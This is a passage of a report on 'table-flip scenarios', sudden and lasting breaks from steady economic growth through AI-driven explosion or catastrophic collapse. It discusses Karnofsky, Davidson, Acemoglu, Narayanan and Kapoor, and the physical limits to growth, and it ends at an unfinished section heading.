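# Table-flip scenarios: how the steady course of economic growth and technology could break

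## What a table-flip scenario is

A table-flip scenario is a future in which economic growth and technology leave their present path suddenly, on a large scale and lastingly. Throughout the lives of people in rich countries today, output per person has risen by about 2% a year, roughly doubling incomes over a generation or so, and new products have arrived at a pace most people can absorb. That path could break if advanced artificial intelligence pushed growth far above anything on record, or if a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroyed much of the world's capacity to produce.

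"Table-flip scenario" is an informal term with no fixed meaning in economics or the study of catastrophic risk. It evokes a player who upends the table in the middle of a game instead of making the next move. Much of the recent discussion starts from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, then led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and was working at the AI company Anthropic by the time of Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025). His essay *This Can't Go On* compares the familiar picture of steady growth with a longer and much less steady history, and names the ways the steadiness could end.

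### Growth, compounding and doubling times

Economists measure the size of an economy by its real GDP, which is the value of the goods and services it produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. World real GDP was $74 trillion in 2019, twice that of 2000, according to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study published by Open Philanthropy. That is growth of about 3.7% a year, well above 2%. Part of the difference comes from population growth, since more people produce more. Another part comes from poor countries catching up, which they can do quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, as China has done.

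The most developed economies have little left to copy, so their growth has to come from new ideas. Karnofsky calls this frontier growth and guesses that it is about 2% a year, a figure he checked against American data. Davidson notes in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* that output per person at the frontier has grown at a constant rate for 150 years.

Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on the increases of earlier years. An economy that grows at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^n times as large after n years, and it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 35 years at 2%. The table also shows three other rates: 0.1%, which 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century* gives as the upper limit for the first 99% of human history; 30%, Davidson's threshold for what he calls explosive growth; and 100%, which Karnofsky uses to illustrate a growth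 explosion.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 700 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | about 34 million times |

Even modest differences in growth rates add up. Over 50 years, growth of 1.5% a year multiplies an economy by 2.1, and growth of 2.5% multiplies it by 3.4. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* makes the same point about compounding, but argues that because frontier economies already find it extremely hard to sustain 3%, we should be cautious about rates ten times as high. That caution is fair, though it concerns how likely explosive growth is, not what the term means.

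Real GDP is an imperfect measure of technology, but no comparable yearly series exists for technology itself. Karnofsky uses a rough substitute, Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, in which 553 of 654 pages cover the years after 1500. He concedes that such reference works probably favour the recent past. GDP and technology could also diverge in future. In The New York Times' *Transcript: Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021), Klein objected that drug trials, houses and cars all need time or materials that clever software does not supply. Karnofsky replied that a surge in technological power would be momentous even if it did little to improve people's lives, and that such an outcome would be very bad news.

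Much besides wealth has changed along the ordinary path. In *Has life gotten better?*, Karnofsky went through the long-run charts on the website Our World in Data and found that extreme poverty had fallen since 1820, while child mortality had fallen and literacy had risen since 1800. Suicide rates had hardly changed, and he thinks life has become much worse for farmed animals. He is wary of treating the human gains as a law of history. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, the overview of the same project, he points out that only six of the 73 charts he checked in Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* begin before 1700, and he concludes that the improvement is mostly a fact about the last few hundred years.

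### Two outlooks and three departures

Karnofsky describes two frames of mind about the future. In the first, Business As Usual, a person looks at a logarithmic chart of the world economy since about 1950, sees a nearly straight line, and extends it. Annual world growth over that period has generally been between slightly below zero and about 7%. Life changes at a tolerable speed. 2019 resembled 2018, differed noticeably from 2010, and differed hugely but not crazily from 1980. In the second frame, This Can't Go On, the chart begins in 5000 BC. The line stays nearly flat for thousands of years and then turns almost vertical, and the period since 1950 takes up only a thin strip at the right-hand edge.

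Both charts use the same data, so the disagreement is about which period of history is the better guide to the future. A defender of Business As Usual can argue that the acceleration is over, and Karnofsky conceded to Klein that growth is not accelerating now and may never accelerate again.

The essay's title also claims more than its central calculation supports. Karnofsky argues that 2% growth would run into physical limits after roughly 8,200 years. That leaves room for several more centuries of 2% growth and is no guide to what will happen by 2100. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him a related question, which was why an unusual growth rate should have any bearing on when a particular technology arrives. Karnofsky answered that his forecast rests on evidence about AI. He uses the strangeness of the present to address the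 objection that any claim to live in an extraordinary century is too wild to consider. That seems to be the right weight to give the present's strangeness.

From the second outlook he draws three departures:

- Stagnation, in which growth slows until the economy stops getting larger and people are left to divide what there is.
- Explosion, in which growth speeds up until the world economy doubles every year, or faster still.
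- Collapse, in which a global catastrophe throws civilization back so far that it never regains today's level of growth, with human extinction as the extreme case.

He acknowledges that something else might happen. The three can also follow one another, since an explosion would have to slow down as it neared its limits.

Explosion and collapse are table-flips. Stagnation would also depart from the present path, but gradually, and many economists would find it the least surprising of the three. Jones, in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that rising education, a better allocation of talent and resources, and a growing share of effort going into research have kept American growth above its long-run rate for more than 50 years, so frontier growth could slow markedly. Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, treats stagnation as the default unless the number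 of minds, human or artificial, working on new ideas keeps growing. Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, rates both stagnation and explosive growth as plausible.

The essay is part of Karnofsky's "most important century" blog post series. He argues that the 21st century could matter more than any other because advanced AI could speed up science and technology so much that a deeply unfamiliar future arrives within decades instead of after thousands of years. Such a sharp break from 2% growth would leave much of the shaping of that future to people now alive, whereas continued 2% growth would give later generations time to shape it.

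### Four tests for a sharp break

Recessions, wars and inventions all knock economies off course, but most fall far short of a table-flip. The four tests below are working criteria for telling the difference, and their thresholds are chosen rather than established by evidence.

- Size: world output ends up at least twice as large as the old path would have made it, or at most half as large.
- Speed: the gap reaches that size within about ten years.
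- Scope: the total for the whole world moves, and not merely the output of one country or region.
- Persistence: the gap is still there a generation later, say after the 35 years that an economy takes to double at 2%.

The tests compare levels of output rather than rates of growth, which can mislead. Suppose the world grew at 30% a year for ten years and then returned to its old rate. Growth would look normal again, but the world would remain about ten times richer than it would otherwise have been. After a disaster, the growth rate can make a country look better off than it is, because ruined countries often grow very fast while they rebuild.

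If the world economy would otherwise have grown 3% a year, output has to grow slightly more than 10% a year to pass both the size and speed tests. Explosive growth of 30% a year would produce the required gap in three years. Growth between those two rates would be unprecedented at world scale but would still fall short of Davidson's definition of explosive growth, so a forecast about explosive growth does not cover it.

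Speed is a separate test because it determines how much time people and institutions have to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years and hard-to-reverse decisions come in quick succession. If the same inventions were spread over a hundred years, parliaments, courts and armies would have far more time to adapt.

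The 2008 recession was too small to count as a table-flip. World output dipped slightly in 2009 and was growing again the next year, and Roodman's figures still show it doubling between 2000 and 2019. Covid-19 hit harder and reached nearly every country within months. It profoundly disrupted daily life, but it was a small departure from the path of growth, because world output fell by only about 3% in 2020 and the following year's rebound more than made up the loss.

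War cut output far more in Germany and Japan, to something like half its wartime peak around 1945. The fall would have met the tests of size and speed if it had been worldwide. It fails on scope because the two countries were only part of the world economy, and on persistence because both had passed their pre-war output by about the mid-1950s.

The Industrial Revolution is the hardest case to judge. Growth rose from under 0.1% a year to over 2%, eventually for the world as a whole, and the change has lasted two centuries. But it took generations to build and spread, which is too slow if a table-flip must happen within ten years. It was still abrupt compared with what came before, because it cut the time an economy needed to double from about 700 years to about 35, a factor of about twenty. Another change of the same proportion would cut today's 35 years to less than two, which means growth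 of nearly 50% a year. The Industrial Revolution is better described as the closest precedent for a table-flip than as a table-flip itself, though anyone who measures speed by the standards of the time could reasonably count it.

A large nuclear war could meet the criteria for size and speed within weeks, and for scope if smoke from burning cities damaged harvests around the world. Whether it met the criterion for persistence would depend on how quickly the survivors could rebuild. Karnofsky's definition of collapse is stricter, requiring that civilization never recover. Under the 35-year standard, a slow recovery is enough, so a large nuclear war would probably qualify, though nobody can check this estimate against experience.

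A century of slowly falling growth is far too slow to count as a table-flip. If growth slid evenly from 2% a year to nothing over 100 years, the economy would end up 2.7 times its present size instead of 7.2 times. That is an enormous loss, but it would take more than 80 years for the economy to be half the size it would otherwise have been. Even if world growth of 3% stopped tomorrow, the gap would take 23 years to become that wide. A downward table-flip therefore requires an actual fall in output.

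### Existential catastrophe, the singularity and transformative AI

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example and would also be a table-flip, but the two ideas only partly overlap. A collapse from which the world recovered after two hundred years would pass all four tests without being existential. Conversely, a tyranny that no one could ever overthrow might destroy that potential while output kept growing at 2% a year. Karnofsky calls this kind of permanence lock-in, and worries about it mainly as something that could follow an explosion. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put the odds of lock-in, given transformative AI, at a quarter, a third or a half, and said he was making the numbers up.

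The technological singularity is a narrower idea than a table-flip because it covers only accelerating progress and usually only one cause, machines that design better machines until progress is too fast for humans to understand. The word comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a formula's value becomes infinite. Roodman fitted a curve to the long history of economic growth, and the curve reaches infinity within this century. Karnofsky reads the infinity as shorthand for the fastest growth possible before limits take hold. Roodman doubted that the exercise had given him much insight into the future, beyond the lesson that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. A table-flip doesn't require infinite growth or machines that improve themselves.

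Transformative AI is a possible cause of a table-flip, but definitions of it differ. One definition calls AI transformative if it changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky's series defines it by ability. On the podcast, he described systems that can do all the key tasks people do to advance science and technology, and he thought such systems would more likely than not appear this century. Transformative AI could also be defined by output, as AI that drives growth past some threshold, such as Davidson's 30%.

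AI could meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. Systems with every skill of a human scientist might still be held back by slow experiments or by a single step that only people can perform, which Karnofsky considers the best objection to his whole argument. Such systems would be transformative by ability but perhaps not by output. AI that took over most office work and driving but contributed nothing to research could change working life as thoroughly as the factory did. Karnofsky also suspects that automating science may be easier than automating every job, because regulators and customers may insist on human doctors and teachers long after laboratories have stopped needing human researchers. AI would then meet the definition by ability while most workplaces had hardly changed.

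The definition by ability is easier to apply because researchers can test a system for the skills it names, whereas an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution becomes certain only in hindsight. The definition by effect is still more useful for discussing growth, so this report uses it from here on. It doesn't specify how quickly the effect must arrive. AI that changed the world as much as steam power and electricity did, and took as long to do it, would be transformative but would not create a table-flip scenario.

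## The case for continued steady growth

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. On a logarithmic chart, where constant growth makes a straight line, it has stayed close to one. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who gave the lecture *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, called even the Great Depression "just a blip" on that line. Growth stayed near this long-run trend through two world wars and the arrival of electric power, cars, antibiotics and computers. At almost any point in those 150 years, a forecaster who assumed that growth over the next few decades would match the last few would have been close to right.

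Jones's survey *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016) has the averages for shorter periods, rounded here to one decimal place.

| Period | Yearly growth of US output per person |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.8% |
| 1929–2007 | 2.2% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.8% |
| 1995–2007 | 2.1% |

Growth has since been slower, at roughly 1.2% a year from 2007, just before the financial crisis, to 2024, and about 1.7% a year from 2010 to 2024. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts growth in total output, which also rises with population, at about 3% a year since 1947, and productivity growth at about 2%.

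The largest deviations from the trend came between 1929 and 1945. Output per person fell by more than a quarter in four years, which left it about a third below the trend. By 1940 it had passed its 1929 level again. The war then raised it far above the trend, and it fell back afterwards. Neither gap was large or lasting enough to count as a table-flip.

### Why large inventions barely moved the trend

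Part of the explanation is that a new technology starts small. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power contributed to British growth only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. An IMF (2025) article on industrial revolutions explains that the industries using steam were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect on overall growth.

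Businesses also have to reorganise before they get the full benefit of a new technology. Steam required workers to move into factories. Many factory owners first used an electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. Computers required firms to change how they ran their offices.

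When a technology spreads slowly, even a large gain adds little to growth in any one year. An invention that eventually raises output by 20%, but takes forty years to do so, adds less than half a percentage point a year. Meanwhile, the gains from older inventions are running out. If new technologies arrive about as fast as old ones fade, total growth can stay level through repeated industrial revolutions. On this account, the 2% already includes the effects of those revolutions, and growth would have been lower without them. AI could then be as important as electricity and still only keep growth at its current rate.

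Jones has a more formal explanation. Ideas differ from objects because any number of people can use the same idea at once, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. But each advance makes the next one harder to achieve. In his model, the growth rate of the stock of ideas A depends on the number of researchers R:

growth of A = R × A^(−β)

The positive number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, A^(−β) shrinks as A rises, and growth slows. Growth stays constant only if research effort keeps increasing, which Jones compares to the Red Queen's race, in which the runners must go faster and faster to hold their pace. In a passage FAI quotes, he and three co-authors estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5.5% a year, to keep output per person growing at a constant rate.

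The economist Thomas Philippon doubts that the trend is exponential. He studies total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In his reading, TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If TFP is 100, an increase of 2 is 2% growth, but at 200 the same increase is only 1%. In 130 years of US data, he finds that the size of the yearly increase changed only once, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. FAI predicts that AI will cause another such change, with a speed-up that could be dramatic but would be temporary. Philippon's finding supports the view that technology changes growth rarely and moderately, but it weakens the claim that 2% is a natural rate to which the economy returns.

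### What economists project for the century

Economists who make long-run forecasts mostly project past growth forward, with wide margins of error. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus (2018) surveyed a small panel of experts and compared their answers with a statistical forecast. The experts' median forecast was that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At 2.1%, incomes in 2100 would be about 6.5 times those of 2010. They would be about 2.4 times as high at 1.0%, one standard deviation lower, and about 17 times as high at 3.2%, one standard deviation higher.

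*An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson, 2022) fits a statistical model to output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and projects that output a hundred years ahead. The model allows for a shared world trend and for countries that catch up with one another at very different speeds. Pooling the countries narrowed the forecasts, but the range after a century was still very wide.

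Neither exercise is much help in judging the chance of sharp breaks, because both concern averages over long periods. If world income per person grew at 2% a year for eighty years and at 30% for ten, the average over the ninety years would be only about 4.8%. A catastrophe that permanently halved income would lower an average of 2.1% to about 1.3%, well within one standard deviation of the experts' median. A forecast of 1.3% could therefore describe either a century of slow growth or one that included a catastrophe. The statistical model also bases its estimate of the likely size of shocks on a period in which the world economy neither exploded nor collapsed. These projections are good evidence about growth in the absence of a sharp break, and they suggest that explosive growth is unlikely, but they provide little evidence about the chance of collapse.

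A forecast of steady growth can include some gains from AI. In *AI addicts won't make better workers*, Amar Bhide reports that Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, is convinced AI will raise productivity meaningfully. But Bhide thinks wider use could lower output per worker, because checking for a chatbot's errors takes time. He relies heavily on his own experience with search tools, which is weak evidence for a claim about the whole economy.

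### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will follow the historical pattern in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to include even major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, which this report does not count as a table-flip. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

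Proponents of steady growth argue that something limits a technology's speed at each stage on its way from the laboratory to the economy. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, named after the essay, divide this path into four stages.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same approach |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
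| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | People need time to learn, and some uses raise safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Products tailored closely to each user | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The gap between the first two stages explains why test results can mislead. An AI system may pass the bar exam, but legal work also involves particular clients and documents. A useful legal product has to handle these with few enough mistakes for a lawyer to rely on it. Developers often learn what goes wrong only after people start using a product, so slow adoption also slows improvement. Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades to develop.

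Adoption then depends on habits. In an interview published by O'Reilly, Narayanan distinguishes how fast capabilities advance from how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models. In his slides, he contrasts the 40% of American adults who used generative AI with the 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in which they used it. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive.

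The last stage may be the slowest, because no single user can complete it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They also observe that earlier technology has already sped up many of the steps AI can take over. Today's bottlenecks often come from regulation or other outside constraints, which a more capable model does not remove.

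This last point matters most to the argument, because better AI might speed up all four stages if they were merely slow at present. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so even a system that could improve its own design could not overcome them. Their forecast therefore does not depend on AI progress stalling, and they warned readers not to treat the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 as evidence for it.

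Opponents dispute both the evidence for this case and the conclusion drawn from it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the team behind the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress faces strict speed limits. The two sides also interpret the same adoption figures differently. A survey found that most American doctors use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this figure includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes, and that the share who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year.

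Another of their examples is the use of reasoning models in ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI released these models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began switching between models automatically. That fits their claim that products matter more than raw capability, but it also shows that a single release can remove an obstacle to adoption. Obstacles such as licensing rules and hospital procedures will probably be harder to remove.

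The two camps set out their differences in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year growth like the growth that followed earlier innovations. The *AI 2027* researchers expect AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating rapidly around the time AI automates AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their claim on that point. Their 2025 guide said that researchers were nowhere near building self-improving AI, and that it would not lead to superintelligence because the outside limits would remain. A footnote added that if self-improving AI did arrive, they would be more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) included this exception in the main claim. He said the framework holds "unless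 and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. He takes that possibility seriously but still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview from the same year, he again expected the effects to take decades.

The qualification leaves the economic argument largely intact, since laws and organisations would still take time to change. But it means that the history of electricity may stop being a guide if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 that draws on two case studies. According to its title, AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, which leaves open that they could do it within the decades the forecast covers.

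### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by arithmetic. He treats the economy as a collection of tasks. Under Hulten's theorem, if a technology lowers the cost of some tasks, total productivity rises by approximately those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them.

He took the first number from estimates of what AI could do at the time. A 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania had found that AI might affect about 20% of US job tasks. Acemoglu judged that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI on only about a quarter of those within ten years, which left about 4.6% of tasks in the economy. For the second number he used evidence on existing AI tools, which suggested an average gain of about 14%. His column in Fortune (2024) gives the result:

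4.6% of tasks × 14% average gain ≈ 0.66% higher productivity after ten years

That is about 0.06% a year, far too little to show up in a 2% trend. His estimate for GDP is higher, at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because firms would also invest in new equipment. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, keeps 0.66% as an upper limit. Acemoglu suspects even this is too high, because the early studies measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

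The multiplication is sound for small savings, but both inputs are based on the AI of 2023 and 2024. If AI affected the full 20% of tasks and halved their cost, the same calculation would give 10% over ten years, or almost one percentage point a year. Growth would rise from 2% to nearly 3%, a historic improvement but far short of a table-flip. Even if AI did that 20% of work at no cost, and everyone it replaced moved into other work, output would rise by only a quarter. To double output this way, AI would have to take over work that makes up half of all costs.

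The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) later made a similar argument against two predictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that US growth will rise to between 10% and 15%, and Elon Musk predicted that it will double to more than 4% within a year. The article says that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the US economy, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by "only 20 percent". Although the article presents this as a small gain, spread over ten years it would add 1.8 percentage points a year, which would come close to doubling US growth in output per person. The calculation counts against Amodei's figure, but for Musk's it mainly raises the question of whether growth could increase that soon.

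According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu wrote that his estimate would change considerably only if AI affected a larger share of tasks within ten years or became better at making new discoveries, such as materials and drugs. His critics say he should have counted discoveries from the start. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* complains that he claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses its most important channel in a sentence. The essay argues that even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing power could double productivity growth.

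That criticism is fair, because making a task cheaper gives the economy a one-time gain, while a faster flow of discoveries raises growth for as long as it lasts. Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate of AI's effect over a decade if it serves as a tool for existing work and its capabilities stay close to those of 2024, so it does not rule out larger effects from AI that does research.

### A technology that could replace researchers

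The main reply to this case is that AI could replace researchers, whereas electricity, computers and the internet changed what people could invent but left the inventing to them. If Jones is right, the 2% trend lasted because more and more people did research. AI that could replace them would change what sustains the trend, so the trend's survival through earlier technologies is weak evidence that it would survive this one. The record of steady growth also begins after the Industrial Revolution, so it leaves out the best-known case of new technology breaking an old pattern of growth.

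Defenders of the steady-growth view can answer that machines have long done part of researchers' work. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations for observatories and laboratories. Machines took over that entire job, but growth did not accelerate because scientists moved on to the work that remained. This example shows that automating much of research need not change the growth trend. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do all research, because no human work would then remain to limit the pace.

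FAI answers that additional researchers would be worth less and less. It cites an estimate that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%, and it expects this return to fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows. It compares them with migrant workers in Qatar, whose supply is so large that each extra worker adds very little. Diminishing returns are real, but Jones's model already includes them, and FAI has no measurement of how much faster they would set in. Its argument is a reason to distrust projections far outside past experience, including confident projections that growth will hardly change.

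The strongest argument for continued steady growth is that discoveries take time to raise output. Someone must first test them, build the equipment and persuade people to buy the product, so even a flood of new ideas might reach the economy slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about AI itself, and it would hold for a time even if AI did all the research. Ten years is a short time for world output to double relative to its old path. The 150-year record cannot show how far AI could shorten the later steps too, because that depends on bottlenecks.

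The case for steady growth is stronger when the feared disaster is of a kind that has already happened. FAI notes that economies recover rapidly from shocks, and takes this as evidence that growth depends on technology and institutions that survive the damage. The United States is a favourable example because the world wars left its factories and cities almost untouched. Germany and Japan are better evidence because they recovered from real destruction, but they had an intact United States to trade with and borrow from. A catastrophe that struck every large economy at once would remove that help.

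Jones's account also poses a problem for the steady view. If research effort has to double every 13 years to sustain 2% growth, the United States would need about fifteen times as much research effort in 2077 as in 2026, and the supply of people is growing far more slowly than that. Someone who expects AI to have only ordinary effects therefore has to explain where the researchers will come from.

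## The case that growth will fade

If the supply of researchers stops keeping pace, growth in Jones's model slows even without a disaster. Magnus Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites a review of long-range projections, which concluded that growth in income per person would probably keep declining in most countries over the coming decades. Some physicists argue that growth has to stop altogether because the matter and energy within reach are finite. Their argument is hard to refute, but it applies over centuries or millennia. The economic argument is less certain, but the slowdown could affect people alive today.

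### Atoms and energy

In Karnofsky's version of the physical argument, an economy that grows 2% a year for 8,200 years becomes 1.02^8200, or about 3×10^70, times as large. He estimates that the Milky Way contains about 5×10^69 atoms. To make that count as high as possible, he uses the highest estimate he could find of the galaxy's mass and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element. Travellers could not get beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years even at the speed of light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

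The economist Robin Hanson made the calculation first. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his figures, in which an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. The choice of growth rate hardly matters, because it only changes how long a given amount of growth takes. Growing by a factor of 10^70 takes about 233 doublings, which is about 8,100 years at 2% a year, about 600 years at 30%, and less than 20 years if the economy doubles every month.

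Limits on energy use imply that growth will fade sooner. On his blog, Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy starts from American energy use, which has grown about 2.9% a year since 1650. For convenience, he lowers the rate to 2.3%, which means a tenfold increase every century, and applies it to the whole world.

| Years of 2.3% growth | Energy use would equal |
|---|---|
| 275 | the output of solar panels on all the world's land, at 20% efficiency |
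| 400 | all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface |
| 1,350 | the entire output of the Sun |
| 2,450 | the output of the galaxy's 100 billion stars |

Murphy uses his table to show that the trend in energy growth cannot continue, not to forecast. He calls his assumptions deeply flawed and expects energy growth to ease as population levels off. Murphy (2022) adds in *Limits to economic growth* that the table's last step is impossible anyway, because light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

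### Can value grow without matter?

However, an Econlib (2009) post replied to Hanson that economics concerns value rather than atoms and energy, and that people could keep getting richer inside simulated worlds after physical goods had run short. The simulations would not have to be accurate down to the microscopic level, so a shortage of computing power need not end this growth either. The objection exposes a gap in the atom calculation, which helps intuition but does not establish a limit, because nothing in economics fixes how much one atom can be worth.

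Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that a single experience could account for all 8,200 years of growth if the market valued it at 10^85 dollars. He then tries to show how strange such values are. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world now produces in a year, that every second of a whole year is that good, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person living through such a year. Growth of 2% would reach this total in about 9,150 years by his figures, or about 9,000 after correcting his number of seconds in a year, which is ten times too high. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those perfect years would have to be some 20 billion times better.

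He thinks people could reach such values only by learning how to arrange matter, and perhaps themselves, to produce far more of whatever they care about. A civilization that could do that would probably approach the limit quickly and then level off, so growing 2% a year for ten thousand years would be an odd way to get there, though he doesn't claim to have proved anything impossible. He also assumes that growth means real gains in what people value. If official statistics overstate those gains, measured GDP could keep rising for longer.

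Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, try to replace this intuition with a bound. Since nothing travels faster than light, a civilization can reach at most a sphere of radius t light-years after t years. The matter inside it grows no faster than t^3, and exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed power of t. Unless the value produced from each kilogram can also rise for ever, the growth rate must fall towards zero.

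One calculation uses assumptions generous to growth and still gives a low average return. If the mass of the Milky Way were turned into 4×10^40 people, each producing $1 million a year for 100,000 years, the return on everything humanity could invest today would be 0.08% a year. If each person instead produced 10^100 dollars a year, the return would still be only about 0.3%. These are averages over a very long period, and growth could run at 2% or far faster early on.

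The weak point is the limit on value per kilogram. Sandberg and Manheim also calculate that the largest number the galaxy could store has about 3×10^133 digits. At 2% growth, a number gains one digit every 116 years, so this limit alone would allow growth for something like 10^135 years. They point out that storing an enormous number is hardly a plausible idea of wealth, but the calculation means that physics alone does not require growth to end within the next ten thousand years. The end date also depends on a judgement about how much value people could get from a given amount of matter, and Karnofsky's judgement seems reasonable for anything resembling human life.

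### The waste-heat limit

For growth that stays on Earth, heat is a nearer problem. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, which gives a simple estimate of the warming:

new temperature = present temperature × ((S + W) / S)^(1/4)

Here S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 121,500 terawatts, and W is human energy use, now about 18 terawatts. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), an economics discussion paper, applies this formula to energy use that grows 2.3% a year. At that rate, the average surface temperature would pass 80°C after 400 years and reach the boiling point of water after about 414. Clean energy would not help, because the calculation counts only the heat from using energy, not the effect of greenhouse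 gases.

Naudé then supposes that a superintelligent AI raises GDP growth to 35% a year, and concludes that the oceans would boil in about 26 years. He means to multiply 35% by 0.9, his assumed correlation between GDP growth and energy growth, but mistakenly uses 35% in the last step. The correct product, 31.5%, gives about 30 years, the figure he uses elsewhere in the paper. A more serious problem is that the multiplication has little justification, because a correlation measures how closely two things move together, not how much energy use rises when GDP rises by 1%.

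Waste heat would cause trouble long before it boiled the oceans. By the same formula, waste heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight would warm the Earth by about 0.7°C. Energy use would then be about 67 times today's level. Reaching that level would take about 185 years at 2.3% growth, or about 13 years at Naudé's corrected AI-driven rate. If energy use grew more slowly than output, the economy would by then be more than 67 times its present size. Heat could therefore stop a growth explosion, but only after the economy had easily passed the size test for a table-flip.

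All these dates assume that energy use keeps rising with output. Murphy acknowledges that the energy needed per dollar of output has been falling by about 1% a year, but he thinks this cannot go on for long. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum.

The economy could also shift towards services that use few resources. Murphy imagines that energy and materials stop growing when they make up half the economy, while the total keeps growing by 2.3% a year. Their share would fall to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing relative to income, and he argues that one rich person could buy up the supply and raise the price.

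This is the least convincing step in his case. Farming has already shrunk to about 1% of the American economy without anyone cornering the food supply. But farmers kept producing more food during that decline, which a fixed supply of resources would not allow.

*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), a University of Chicago study, combines a model of waste heat with one in which population growth drives productivity. Under different plausible assumptions, heat either stops growth within a few hundred years or never does. Faster population growth can postpone the limit because more people produce more innovation, but slower population growth can postpone it too. The study also finds that people have been able to switch away from scarce resources, and it does not rule out growth lasting for thousands of years.

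None of these limits is close enough to stop growth this century. At 2.3% growth a year, world energy use in 2100 would be about 100 terawatts, less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. An economy growing 2% a year would be a little over four times its present size by then. Karnofsky can fairly conclude from the atom calculation that if growth at today's rate can last only about 82 more centuries, this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be.

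### Why ideas may get harder to find

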